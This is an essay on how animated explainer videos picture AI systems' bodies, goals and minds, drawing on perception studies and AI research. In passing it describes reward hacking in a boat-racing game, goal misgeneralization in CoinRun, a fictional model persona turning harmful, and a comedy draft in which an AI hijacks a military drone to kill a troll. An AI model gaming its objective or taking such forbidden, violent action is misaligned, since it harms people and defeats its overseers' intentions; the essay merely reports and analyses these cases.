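# How animated explainers picture an AI system's goals and mind

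## What does an animator have to invent when drawing an AI?

An explainer animation is a short narrated video that uses drawn or computer-made images to teach an idea. Studios and independent creators make them about artificial intelligence (AI), often to warn that future AI systems could act against the wishes of the people who build them. The program behind a modern chatbot is a very large set of numbers running on many computers at once, so it has no visible shape for an artist to simplify, as a volcano or a heart does. The artist has to invent a body for it, decide where that body ends, place it somewhere, and find a visible sign of its goals. Viewers may take all four as information about the system, including details the artist chose only to fill the frame.

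People who pick still pictures for the news have the same problem. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, the writer, a journalist, admits having used both usual solutions: a robot with eerie human features and mysterious lines of code on a blue background.

### What there is to draw

A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the network inside it as layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, and nobody writes the resulting abilities by hand.

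The first stage of training, called pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any document, such as a news article, a piece of code or an argument on a web forum. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gives the example of a short story that a base model helped to write. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the job himself and sends a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, the model needs some working representation of what Linda believes and what David wants. The paper compares a base model to an author who has to understand the psychology of many characters.

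Post-training then shapes the base model into an assistant. Developers feed it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the weights to bring the Assistant's replies closer to what people prefer, partly through reward, a number used to make some behaviours more likely and others less likely. The product that people use includes more than the finished model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

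Developers build an AI agent by connecting a model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, and adding software that lets it plan, act and keep working towards a goal that a user has typed in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents by their capabilities for perception, planning, memory and execution. These are engineering terms, but it is hard to draw perception without eyes, or planning without something like a thought bubble.

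An animator has to decide where to place the AI. The most familiar picture of an AI system, the chat window, already suggests that it is on the other side of the screen. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, points out that companies design these windows to look like the messaging apps people use to talk to friends and family, so users come to think of a conversation partner on the other side. Its researchers consider this inaccurate for current systems. One trained model can serve many conversations at once, through copies running on different machines, and no single location corresponds to that conversation partner.

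Philosophers disagree about what a user is talking to, and their answers would change the number of figures on screen. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. He credits it only with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". An animator who followed him would draw a new figure for every conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out two alternatives built around the persona, a character that a language model produces in its text. On the first, a change of persona halfway through a conversation replaces one mind with another, so the animator would need two figures where Chalmers's view requires one. On the second, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that are at work whenever a given persona is active, so two users talking to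 the same persona on the same running model would share a figure. It is still an open question whether there is a mind there at all, but a studio that draws one robot has taken a position on how many there would be, probably without realizing it.

### Model, character and goal

A drawing of an AI system can refer to the trained model, the assistant character that speaks, or the goal that explains what the system does. Most of the confusion in this area comes from using one figure for all three. The figure's body suggests the model, its voice belongs to the assistant, and the direction it walks suggests a goal, so the viewer reasonably concludes that these are three aspects of one creature.

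Marks and colleagues call the Assistant, the character a user talks to, "a very different type of entity" from the language model that produces it. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the model but sensible to attribute them to the character, in the way that a reader can discuss David's motives. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, makes the same point with Hamlet, whose psychology people can discuss though he isn't real. The same model can also produce text without the character. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a chat, it didn't reply as the Assistant or write a poem. It treated the sentence as a fragment of a programming notebook and filled in the rest of the file.

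A language model playing a character can keep some of its usual traits, though. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned books and scripts into simulated story worlds, had language models play the characters, and compared each decision with the same model's decision without the persona. In three out of four choices, the model's default was already something the persona would accept. When the two diverged, the model's default was more cautious. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examined a Gemma model, one of Google's openly available models, with a technique that splits its internal activity into separate features. All four role-play personas in the study kept a substantial core of features associated with the Assistant, which ordinary story-writing lacked. A cartoon in which the AI system changes its mask and becomes someone else entirely would therefore overstate the difference, at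 least for the models in these two studies.

The goal is harder to draw, because it isn't a part of the system that anyone can point to. Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states, though they concede that the term has no well-established definition. In practice, researchers infer a goal from what a system does across different situations, and they can get it wrong.

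Writers on alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have two main accounts of how an unintended goal arises. In specification gaming, the designers write down the wrong target and the system hits it. Google DeepMind (2020) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that got points for hitting green blocks along the track and ended up driving in circles. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a subtler failure, in which the specification is correct and the system still learns something else. Their companion site for *Goal Misgeneralization* illustrates it with CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to dodge enemies and collect a coin, which always sits at the right end. The researchers trained an agent on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent ran to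 the end of the level all the same. It had kept its skill at running and dodging, and the coin had apparently never been what it was after. (The researchers say openly that they cherry-picked the clips, so these show what can happen and don't measure how often.)

In an animation of the training levels, a thought bubble with a coin in it would fit everything on screen, and so would one with an arrow pointing right, because the agent behaves identically under both goals. The coin would be wrong, but nothing in those levels shows that. An animator who draws either bubble is making a claim about the agent's goal that the researchers could establish only by changing the game.

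A careful script can keep model, character and goal distinct. *How misaligned AI personas lead to human extinction*, a video by the studio Rational Animations, follows Omega, a fictional future model that runs as a vast number of parallel copies. During training Omega learns a helpful persona, which the narrator calls Omega-L, and some copies later develop a harmful one, Omega-W. The narrator attributes abilities to the model, which can outdo any human at a computer whichever persona is active, and intentions to the persona. The narrator doesn't specify Omega-W's exact goal and says only that it isn't what the builders want. One careless drawing could undo these distinctions. If a single robot's eyes turned red when Omega-W appeared, a viewer would think that Omega as a whole had turned, when in the story the helpful copies are still there and could in principle help catch the others.

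### Five conventions

The rest of the discussion concerns five ways of putting an AI system on screen.

- Glowing eyes make attention visible, because the system now seems to be looking at something or someone.
- A blob makes a boundary visible: whatever moves as one piece looks like one thing.
- A cute robot gives the system a body and a social role, such as that of a small helper.
- A tentacled monster, sometimes behind a smiling mask, makes visible a gap between a friendly voice and the strange machinery that produces it.
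- A counter or meter makes visible a quantity that the system supposedly tries to push up or down.

Animators' images of AI can depict different things. Eyes and friendly faces fit the assistant character best, the monster's body stands for the model, and a counter stands for a goal. A blob is convenient partly because it could stand for any of the three.

To anthropomorphize is to present or see something non-human as having human thoughts, feelings or motives. Some researchers also count attributing a human form to it, as in a 2020 definition that *Humanizing Machines* (2025) includes in a survey of the literature. The narrower sense is more useful for animation, since a plain circle that hesitates before a door may seem to have an inner life, while a figure with arms and legs may not. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) sorts the human qualities that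 people attribute to AI systems into senses, feelings, thought, and intentions or goals. The scheme covers wording such as "the model sees" and "the model wants", but it also fits an artist's devices fairly well. Eyes suggest senses, a smile suggests feelings, and a lunge towards an object suggests an intention.

To alienate an AI system, in the sense used here, is to present it as strange and unlike a human mind. This often competes with anthropomorphizing. Marks and colleagues contrast the view of AI systems as alien creatures, whose goals and patterns of thought people cannot make sense of, with the view of them as something like digital humans. Yet a single image can both alienate and anthropomorphize. The news robot's human features encourage a viewer to look for thoughts and feelings behind its face, while its eeriness suggests that they won't be of a familiar kind. The masked monster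 combines a humanlike mask with an alien body. Even without the mask, a monster that plots and hungers has human motives. An artist who chooses tentacles to avoid anthropomorphizing an AI system may still give it human intentions.

### Who makes these videos, and who checks them

Rational Animations is a useful case because its makers have written publicly about their aims. Emanuele Ascani and Michela Biancini founded the channel in February 2021. In a founding statement that May, its scriptwriter, who posts under the name Writer, gave its long-term mission as making high-quality animated videos about rationality and effective altruism. Rationality here means the study of how to reason better, as practised by an online community around the forum LessWrong, and effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The channel aimed to bring these ideas to a broader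 audience and to organise fundraisers. It then had one writer, who also narrated, one animator, and a grant from a fund within the effective altruism movement. AI was not yet its main subject. The channel has since become a nonprofit studio with about 450,000 subscribers and what Ascani calls a strong focus on AI safety.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) also describes advocacy groups that pay or train online creators to cover the dangers of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has funded 30 such media projects, and the British campaign group ControlAI sponsors videos on established science channels. The newspaper adds that most experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity. Much of this output is people talking to a camera, but some of it is animated.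 Rational Animations made one video with ControlAI, whose founder, Andrea Miotti, worked on the script. According to Rational Animations' *RA x ControlAI video*, the group gave extensive feedback over several rounds. A campaign group's feedback can make a script more accurate, but it is hardly an independent check on how alarming the video should be.

The drawings take shape at the storyboard stage, when a team plans a video as a sequence of sketches. In a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, a maker of science explainers recalled meetings in which the team replaced a weak line with one they could illustrate, so the need for a picture sometimes determines the wording. Under the founding statement of 2021, a commenter asked whether anyone else reviewed the channel's scripts and recommended readers from inside and outside the movement. Writer said in a later comment that scripts and storyboards go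 through "multiple rounds of feedback" and that the team tries hard to avoid anything misleading. Mistakes still get through. In the same comment, Writer admitted that critics had been broadly right about a technical error in a published script, though the script's main author still disputed the error.

Rational Animations also offered strangers between $25 and $500 for useful feedback on the draft of a comedy series about an AI system that goes wrong. In one episode, the characters ask the system to stop an internet troll's comments, and it takes over a military drone to kill him. One reader objected that cutting off the man's internet connection would be far easier. Another doubted that the joke would work in a world where an ordinary assistant could install the right plug-in. The most searching comment was about a late twist, in which the system turns out to have been designed to be hostile.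 The reader warned that viewers would conclude they had nothing to worry about from an AI system whose builders were really trying to make it safe.

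## Why do viewers see intentions in a moving blob?

A blob, the barest of the five conventions, is a closed outline with no face, limbs or voice. An animator might choose one to avoid making an AI system look like a person, but this often fails as soon as the blob moves. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* compares two clips that differ in one detail. In the first, a red circle hits a green circle and knocks it away, and the scene looks like billiards. In the second, the green circle moves off just before the red one arrives, and the red circle seems to want to catch the green one, which seems to want to escape.

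### Two triangles and a disc

The psychologists Heider and Simmel (1944) gave the classic demonstration in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*. They cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard and filmed them on a glass plate, moving them slightly between exposures. The film lasts about two and a half minutes and shows the shapes moving around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. The large triangle repeatedly bumps the small one, follows the disc around inside the rectangle, and later circles the outside behind the other two. After they leave, it hits the rectangle until the walls break.

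Heider and Simmel showed the film twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women. They gave 34 of the women no instruction except to write down what happened. Of these, 19 told a connected story, and 33 described the shapes as living beings, nearly always people, though two saw birds. The remaining woman described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, but still called the large triangle "he".

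Another 36 women were told to treat the shapes as people and to answer ten questions about them. They predictably saw people, but they also agreed closely about what those people were like. All but one described the large triangle with words like "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". Thirty-three said the disc went into the house to get away from the fight or to hide. Half explained the fight as two men quarrelling over a woman.

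The last 44 women saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories no longer matched. One woman saw a prisoner escaping his executioner, another a married couple arguing over a child, and a third saw Man struggling with Fate. The shapes and their paths were the same, and only the order of events had changed. Heider and Simmel concluded that viewers can't tell a motive from a movement alone. A disc that enters a house may be hiding, pursuing someone or obeying a push, and viewers decide which from the surrounding events. In their example of two animals running in file through high grass, a dog behind a rabbit is chasing it, while a small rabbit behind a big one is following it.

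So movement prompts viewers to look for a purpose, and the rest of the story largely determines which purpose they find. Varrier and Finn (2026) call the effect highly robust and note that it holds across cultures and without prompting. Viewers may still differ in how readily they see animacy in moving shapes. In *Chasing the supernatural*, a conference study, Bai, Weisman and colleagues (2025) linked this perception to people's spiritual experiences.

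So much happens in the 1944 film that it can't show which features of the movement make viewers see intentions. Later researchers tested the features separately, often with infants, who have had little time to learn the conventions of cartoons.

### Going round an obstacle

*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reviews two sets of experiments on efficient movement that Gergely, Csibra and colleagues published in 1995 and 1999. Infants watched an animation in which a ball jumped over an obstacle and came to rest against a second ball. The researchers repeated the animation until the infants lost interest, then removed the obstacle and showed two new clips. In one, the ball made the same jump, and in the other it went straight to the second ball, a path the infants had never seen it take.

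Nine- and twelve-month-olds looked longer at the familiar jump than at the new straight path, though the straight path should have surprised them more if they were only remembering the movement. This suggests that they saw the ball as heading for the other ball by the shortest available route, and that the pointless jump broke this pattern. A control group had first watched a version with the obstacle behind the moving ball, so that the jump never cleared anything. These infants showed no such preference.

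Infants could also infer a hidden obstacle from the ball's movement. In a later animation, a screen hid whatever the ball was jumping over. When the researchers removed the screen, twelve-month-olds looked longer if there was nothing behind it. They had apparently expected an obstacle, because the jump made no sense without one.

Infants can see a goal in a shape's movement without signs that it moves by itself, although those signs help. *Goal attribution without agency cues* (Csibra, Gergely and colleagues, 1999) tested the simpler explanation that infants see a purpose in anything that starts moving by itself. With the signs of self-propelled movement removed, nine- and twelve-month-olds still treated the efficient approach as directed at a goal. In later work, Csibra reports that twelve-month-olds were readier to see goals in shapes that moved by themselves than in shapes that something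 else had launched.

Wasted movement makes viewers less likely to see a goal. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review, cites several studies in which inefficient action seems to have stopped infants of seven to twelve months from seeing one. Schachner and Carey (2013) also describe inefficiency as evidence against a supposed goal, but they point out that people everywhere watch dance and ritual. An animator who adds loops and wobbles to make a blob charming may therefore make it seem less like it is heading somewhere, or make it look as if it is dancing. It is hard to say how much decoration an animator can add before viewers stop seeing a goal. In *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, Premack and Premack (1997) imagined a ball that clears a barrier but turns two somersaults on the way, and admitted that no theory could predict whether an infant would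 still see a goal.

### Chasing and facing

Viewers can infer a goal without seeing it achieved. In another experiment that Csibra describes, a big ball followed a small one across the screen. The small ball slipped through a narrow gap between two barriers, and the big ball went round them and carried on in the same direction until both were out of sight, without catching the small one. The researchers then widened the gap. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the big ball took its old detour than when it went straight through. A separate group saw the end of the chase, where the small ball stopped, and looked longer if the big ball went past it and left. Both results fit the idea that the infants thought the big ball was trying to catch the small one. This matters for warnings about AI, which often show a system moving towards a goal it hasn't yet reached.

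A shape may not need to follow its target to look as if it is hunting it. In *The Wolfpack Effect*, Gao, McCarthy and Scholl (2010) filled a display with small darts that moved at random but kept turning to point at a moving disc. The darts looked like a pack hunting the disc, but this impression disappeared when they pointed at right angles to it instead. When participants steered the disc themselves and had to escape a real pursuer, they did worse if the surrounding darts kept pointing at the disc.

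A perfectly round blob has no front, so an animator who wants it to face something has to add one, such as a bulge, a pointed end or a pair of eyes.

It also helps that the blob is a single object. In *The 'Units' of Perceived Animacy*, van Buren, Gao and Scholl (2016) asked people to spot a "wolf" disc chasing a "sheep" disc among other discs moving at random. They compared displays of separate discs with displays in which lines joined discs, and concluded that people detect chasing in whole, separate objects. If so, the blob's outline both marks where the AI system ends and makes pursuit easier to see than it would be in a drawing of many linked machines.

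### A furry object that answers back

Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow*, tested responsiveness with something close to a real-life blob: a lopsided, dog-sized object covered in brown fake fur, with no distinct body parts. It had eyes, a nose and ears for some infants but not for others. For a minute, it either beeped when the infant made a sound and flashed a light when the infant moved, or replayed the beeps and flashes that another infant had set off. The replayed version was just as lively, but its timing was unrelated to what the infant watching it did.

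The object then turned 45 degrees towards one of two lamps. The researchers counted how often each infant looked the same way as the object and subtracted the looks in the other direction, so random looking would give an average score of zero. They tested 83 twelve-month-olds and analysed data from 80.

| What the infant faced | Infants | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive person | 15 | 1.62 |
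| Responsive object with a face | 13 | 1.54 |
| Responsive object without a face | 20 | 1.35 |
| Unresponsive object with a face | 13 | 1.18 |
| Unresponsive object without a face | 19 | −0.46 |

Infants followed the turn of a faceless lump about as readily as they followed a person's, if the lump had been responding to them. Movement alone wasn't enough, because the only score indistinguishable from chance was for an object that also turned by itself but hadn't responded to the infants.

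In earlier work with the same object, Johnson asked adults to watch an experimenter interact with it and then explain what they saw. If the object had a face or responded, they said things like "Maybe it wanted me to talk to it." If it had no face and did not respond, they mostly described a brown thing that made a noise and turned.

The adult result is the better guide to video. A film can't respond to its viewer, so it can only show a blob responding to someone else on screen. Beier and Carey (2013) argue that infants use different mechanisms to detect an agent that responds to them and one that responds to someone else. Detecting an agent from its response to someone else depends more on context. Johnson's adults watched the object respond to someone else, and they still talked about what it wanted.

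### Being after something and feeling something

The word "wanted" can mean that the object was working towards a result or that it felt a longing. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) found that people judge something like these two qualities separately.

Researchers analysed 2,399 completed online surveys from 2,040 people. Each survey asked the respondent to compare 13 characters, two at a time, on one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans. The characters included a baby, adults, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. The 18 capacities fell into two groups, and ratings within each group rose and fell together across the characters. Experience, the capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain and joy. Agency, the capacity to plan and act, included planning, memory, self-control and thought.

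Respondents gave Kismet a moderate score for agency and a very low one for experience. They rated God even more unevenly, with a great deal of agency and little experience. A robot could therefore seem able to pursue a goal but unable to mind if it failed.

This difference carried over into moral judgements. The more agency a character had, the more people thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). The more experience it had, the more painful people thought it would be to harm it (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). A viewer who sees only agency in a blob may blame it and be happy to see it unplugged. If the blob also seems to suffer, unplugging it becomes unpleasant to watch and raises a moral question that may not be covered in the script.

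I would not put much weight on Kismet's exact position.

Respondents compared photographs and short written descriptions, not moving figures. Gray and colleagues also described the robot as perceiving social signals and sending back "his own" through gaze, facial expression and babbling. A faceless blob without that description might score differently. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) call it premature to conclude that people divide mental life into two core parts. The two dimensions may instead describe how people tell different beings apart. That weaker reading is enough here because the question is how viewers place an AI system among other beings.

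The survey also shows why "want" is an ambiguous word for a narrator. Gray and colleagues defined planning as making plans and working towards a goal, and it belonged mainly with agency. Desire, defined as "longing or hoping for things", was strongly tied to both agency and experience, but more to experience. Hunger belonged almost wholly with experience. "The system is working towards more computing power" and "the system is hungry for computing power" may describe the same behaviour, but the second implies that the system has a feeling.

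### A blob and a power socket

Suppose an animator draws a grey blob sliding towards a power socket to show an AI system that tries to keep itself supplied with electricity. The likely reactions below are predictions from experiments, many of them on infants, that used other shapes.

In the simplest version, the blob slides across an empty floor in a straight line and stops at the socket. It moves by itself and in a constant direction, which is some evidence of a goal. But a puck on ice would take the same path, and viewers who see the blob as heading for the socket do so largely because the socket is the only other thing in the picture.

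Now the animator puts a wall in the way, and the blob goes round it by the shortest route, which adds efficiency to its movement. A puck would have hit the wall, so the detour makes sense only if the blob is heading for something on the other side. Viewers will probably expect the blob to take a new route if the wall moves, and to go straight if the wall disappears. They still can't tell whether its goal is the socket or just that corner of the room.

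Finally, a person unplugs the socket unit and carries it across the room, and the blob turns and slides after her. Premack and Premack proposed a very similar test, in which infants watch a black ball repeatedly head for a red one. The red ball is then moved, to see whether infants are surprised if the black ball keeps to its old path. They mention unpublished data in which 11-month-old infants expected the ball to adjust. The blob's change of course rules out the corner of the room as its goal. It also adds responsiveness, because the blob now reacts to what somebody does, and makes the scene look like a chase.

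The chase creates a new ambiguity, though, because the person and the socket move together and the blob could be after either. A viewer who has just watched a frightening scene will probably see a predator, and one who has watched the person feed the blob may see a pet. To resolve the ambiguity, the animator would need to show her putting the socket down and walking away, much as the researchers moved the coin in CoinRun.

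None of these versions shows that the blob feels anything, since it would move in exactly the same way without hunger. Seeing the socket can lead viewers to add hunger because they know what it is like to need food, and a narrator who calls the blob "starving" will reinforce that impression.

### What a successful prediction proves

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. A person playing chess against a computer does this sensibly when she assumes that the program will try to save its queen. She is usually right, without knowing anything about its code.

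Gergely and his colleagues at first described their infants as taking this stance towards the ball. Premack and Premack objected that the experiment showed only that the infants attributed a goal to it. A creature that follows a target to the left doesn't need a belief about turning left. Perceiving the target's change of direction may be enough to make it turn.

Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, proposed a simpler account themselves. They begin with the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its result and the facts of the situation, while "It wanted to be on the other side" attributes the crossing to a representation of that result inside the chicken. Adults tend to give the second kind of explanation. Shown the jumping circle, they say that it wants to reach the other circle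 and thinks it can't pass through the obstacle. The first kind predicts the same jump, and Csibra and Gergely think infants start with it.

They couldn't rule out that infants were attributing wishes. Later evidence supports their distinction between the two explanations. Csibra cites studies in which people with autism, who often have severe difficulty attributing mental states to others, attributed goals to animated shapes in the same way as typical children.

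A robot vacuum cleaner shows how little a real machine may need to seem to have intentions. When its battery runs low, it returns to its dock, gets round the chair legs, and may find the dock again after someone has moved it. An owner who thinks "it wants to recharge" will predict all this correctly, and so will an engineer who knows that the machine drives towards a signal and turns when it bumps into something. Their correct predictions don't show which explanation is right, or give any reason to think that an empty battery is unpleasant for the vacuum cleaner.

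Dennett held that if people can reliably predict a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, then it has beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense, and there is no further inner wish to look for. His critics think that wanting something requires a particular kind of internal state, so two systems could behave alike even though only one of them wants anything. Which view is right affects whether a narrator may say that an AI system "wants" electricity, but neither view treats successful prediction as evidence that the system feels a lack of it.

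Even a prediction based on an animation depends on trusting its makers. Heider and Simmel's cardboard triangle had no goal, yet 33 of 34 viewers saw a living thing. The blob finds its way around the wall because somebody drew it doing so. By showing this, the video's makers in effect claim that a real AI system would overcome such obstacles, and only tests on real systems can support that claim.

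## What do eyes, faces and cuteness add to a drawn robot?

Drawing eyes on a round blob is the quickest way to give it a front. With two dots for eyes, a grey circle can look at a power socket before it moves. The size, colour and shape of the dots strongly affect whether it looks like a hunter or a pet, as with the red lights in a killer robot's head or the huge eyes of a helpful little one.

HAL 9000, the computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew in Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), appears as a round camera lens with a red glow. Eney, an AI assistant from the software company MacPaw, is also round but is meant to look friendly. In *Thinking Outside The Box*, MacPaw's character producer, Hrzhehorzhevskyi, explains that the team found a circle the most approachable shape and relied on the eyes to show emotion. They chose pink because it seemed warm and stood out among the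 many AI products that use blue, a colour usually associated with intelligence. They also limited Eney's movements and expressions to make it cheerful without being childish. Hrzhehorzhevskyi describes the designers' intentions but gives no measurements of how users see Eney.

### What viewers read in an eye

A visible pupil shows where an eye is pointing, so viewers can tell what the character is attending to and guess what it will do next. In the wolfpack experiment, darts looked like hunters just because they kept pointing at a disc, and viewers are much more used to reading direction from eyes. An animator can show a goal by turning the robot's eyes toward the socket a moment before its body follows. If the eyes then turn to the camera, the robot seems to be watching the viewer.

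Giving a robot eyes helps the story but only loosely matches the technology. Chatbots and agents don't need a line of sight, and a pair of eyes implies a single point of view even if the system is running as thousands of copies.

Viewers look to eyes for signs of feeling too. Schein and Gray (2015), in *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley*, showed 110 people in public places around a New England university a photograph of a middle-aged man. Some saw it intact, some with the nose cut out, and some with the eyes cut out. People found the eyeless man creepier than the other two, less able to feel pain and fear, and more likely to be soulless. Cutting out the nose made no reliable difference to any of these ratings.

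The eyeless man also seemed to have less agency than the intact man, but not reliably less than the man without a nose, so the clearest loss was in experience. That loss statistically accounted for only part of the creepiness. Holes in a face also look like an injury, and "disgusting" was one of the words in the creepiness score.

Kim and McGill found that putting human eyes on gambling machines made people who felt powerless see more risk and people who felt powerful see less, as described in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026). A video warning that humanity may lose control of AI could well make its viewers feel powerless, and if it does, eyes on a drawn robot might add to their alarm. But the study was about gambling risk, and its participants were not watching a story.

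### A light that never blinks

A robot eye drawn as a plain glowing light has no pupil, eyelid or brow, so viewers can't tell exactly where it is looking or when it has stopped. It still suggests attention but shows almost no sign of doubt, tiredness or sympathy. This makes it a simple way to draw an AI system that pursues a goal without caring about the people in its way. Because the light never closes, it also suggests constant surveillance, which may not be in the script.

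If such a red light frightens viewers, it is probably because they expect the robot to do something terrible, not because it seems to lack feelings. The eyeless photograph is disturbing because people expect a man to have feelings and this one seems to have none, but they don't expect feelings from a robot. On Schein and Gray's account, a robot with expressive eyes should be the eerie one, because it seems to have feelings that people don't expect in a machine.

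Films have taught viewers to associate certain kinds of eyes with danger. Schein and Gray begin with horror films, which give zombies blank white eyes, vampires glowing blood-coloured ones and the possessed black ones. In 2001: A Space Odyssey, HAL's lens looks the same during a polite conversation as it does during a murder, so the menace has to come from the plot. An animator who draws a red lens today can rely on viewers who know the film or one of its many imitations to find it menacing. Red also marks stop signs, alarms and recording cameras. An animator who gives a robot red eyes in the opening shot signals that it is dangerous before the narrator gives any reason to think so.

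There is little evidence on colour. Schein and Gray discuss glowing eyes but tested only missing eyes, and MacPaw's reasons for choosing pink are a designer's judgement. Researchers could test the effect fairly simply by animating one robot performing one action, changing only its eye colour and whether it blinks, and asking viewers what it is about to do. Without such results, it is reasonable to treat red eyes as a well-understood film convention, but not to estimate how much more dangerous they make a robot seem.

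### Babies, pets and small robots

The ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed in the 1940s that certain infant-like proportions make adults want to care for whatever has them. His list, known as the baby schema, includes a head that is large for the body, a high forehead, big eyes set low in the face, round cheeks and short, thick limbs. Puppies and kittens have many of these features, and an artist can easily give them to a robot.

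Eyes, faces and cuteness suggest that a drawn robot has feelings and is helpless. According to Schein and Gray, people expect adults to have both agency and experience, children and animals to have only experience, and robots to have only agency. A cute robot therefore combines nearly opposite expectations, since its metal body suggests a thing that carries out plans while its proportions suggest a creature that feels and needs looking after. That may suit a video about a clumsy household assistant, but in a warning about a system that could outmanoeuvre its developers, the proportions play down the agency that makes the system dangerous.

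In the survey by Gray and colleagues, people thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death. If baby-like features make a robot seem less capable of planning, viewers will probably blame it less when something goes wrong, and may mistake a deliberate act in the script for an accident.

Research on games played for money gives this some indirect support. In the experiments reported in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, people played two games with bots. In the dictator game, a player decides how much money to share. In the trust game, a player hands money over and hopes the other side will return some of the proceeds. The researchers varied the bot's picture from very machine-like to very human-like, and in a further experiment described its capacities in words. Perceived experience made people more generous,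 and perceived agency made them more trusting.

People may therefore be kinder to a robot that seems to feel without having more confidence in it. The games don't show whether people would also forgive such a robot, because the bots in them had made no mistake to forgive. The pictures also differed in how human they looked, which is not the same as how cute they looked. *Robots with Display Screens* has the same limitation. It found that a physical robot seemed to have more mind and a better personality when the face on its screen was more human-like. Neither study measured whether cuteness makes an AI system look less threatening.

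A columnist in Asia News Network's *AI is now acceptable, it just has to be cute* is much more confident, arguing that adorable animals have done more to win people over to AI than displays of technical skill. The columnist also asks why AI is "friend-shaped" if it threatens creativity, which is a good question for an animator. AI-generated dramas about dogs and cats have attracted hundreds of millions of views, but those figures don't show that cuteness makes people accept AI. Viewers may enjoy the dramas and still dislike the technology that produced them, or not know that AI was involved.

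### Why a feeling machine makes people uneasy

Human-like faces may also put viewers off. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots look almost human and become unsettling. He called this drop in liking the uncanny valley. Researchers still disagree about when and why it occurs.

Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that a human-like face is unnerving because it makes a machine seem able to feel. They recruited 120 people in subway stations and campus dining halls and showed each a 12-second video of Kaspar, a child-like robot. Half the clips showed its face, and the rest showed it from behind, with only wiring and electrical parts visible. In a second experiment, 45 people read about a supercomputer that had no human form. In a third, 44 people saw a picture of a man and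 read a description of him.

| What people saw or read about | Average unease, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Robot filmed from behind | 1.32 |
| Robot with its face visible | 1.77 |
| Powerful but otherwise normal computer | 1.22 |
| Computer that could plan and control itself | 1.36 |
| Computer that could feel hunger and fear | 3.27 |
| Normal man | 1.88 |
| Man who could not plan | 1.98 |
| Man who could not feel | 2.88 |

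People who could see Kaspar's face felt more uneasy and credited the robot with more feeling, but not with more agency. Their unease was slight, averaging less than 2 on a scale where 1 meant "not at all". A few written words about a computer's hunger and fear had a far larger effect than any face.

For an animator, this makes the narration at least as important as the drawing. A line about a computer afraid of being switched off could unsettle viewers even if the screen shows a grey box. People in this experiment were quite comfortable with a computer that could plan ahead, although planning is what most worries people who write about dangerous AI. Unease of this kind is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous people think a machine is.

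Gray and Wegner acknowledge that they used few examples and that other causes probably contribute. They mention that monkeys also react to almost-real faces, which is hard to explain by ideas about what machines can feel. A second weakness of the Kaspar experiment is that the view from behind removed the eyes, mouth and skin all at once, so the result can't be credited to any one of them. *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* describes another theory, that people expect a human-looking robot to behave like a person and feel uneasy when it moves mechanically.

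Stein and Ohler (2017), in *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, used a setup closer to animation and varied only what people believed about the characters. As Digital Trends describes the experiment, 92 participants in virtual reality headsets watched the same scene of computer-made characters making small talk. The researchers told some participants that humans controlled the characters and others that a computer did. They also told them either that the conversation was scripted or that an AI system had created it. Participants reported unease when they thought the characters were relatively intelligent.

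Everyone saw the same scene, so appearance can't explain the difference. An animated figure may become creepier when the narrator reveals that it is thinking for itself. But a headset puts the viewer inside the scene, near life-sized figures, which is much more intimate than watching a cartoon on a phone.

Audiences love tearful little robots with enormous eyes, which is hard to explain if apparent feeling makes machines eerie. The most likely explanation is that viewers expect objects in cartoons to have feelings, so an emotional robot surprises them no more than a talking teapot does. If so, unease should return when a video moves from cartoon to documentary and the narrator claims that a real system suffers. This explanation fits the theory, but the experiments on Kaspar and the supercomputer did not test it.

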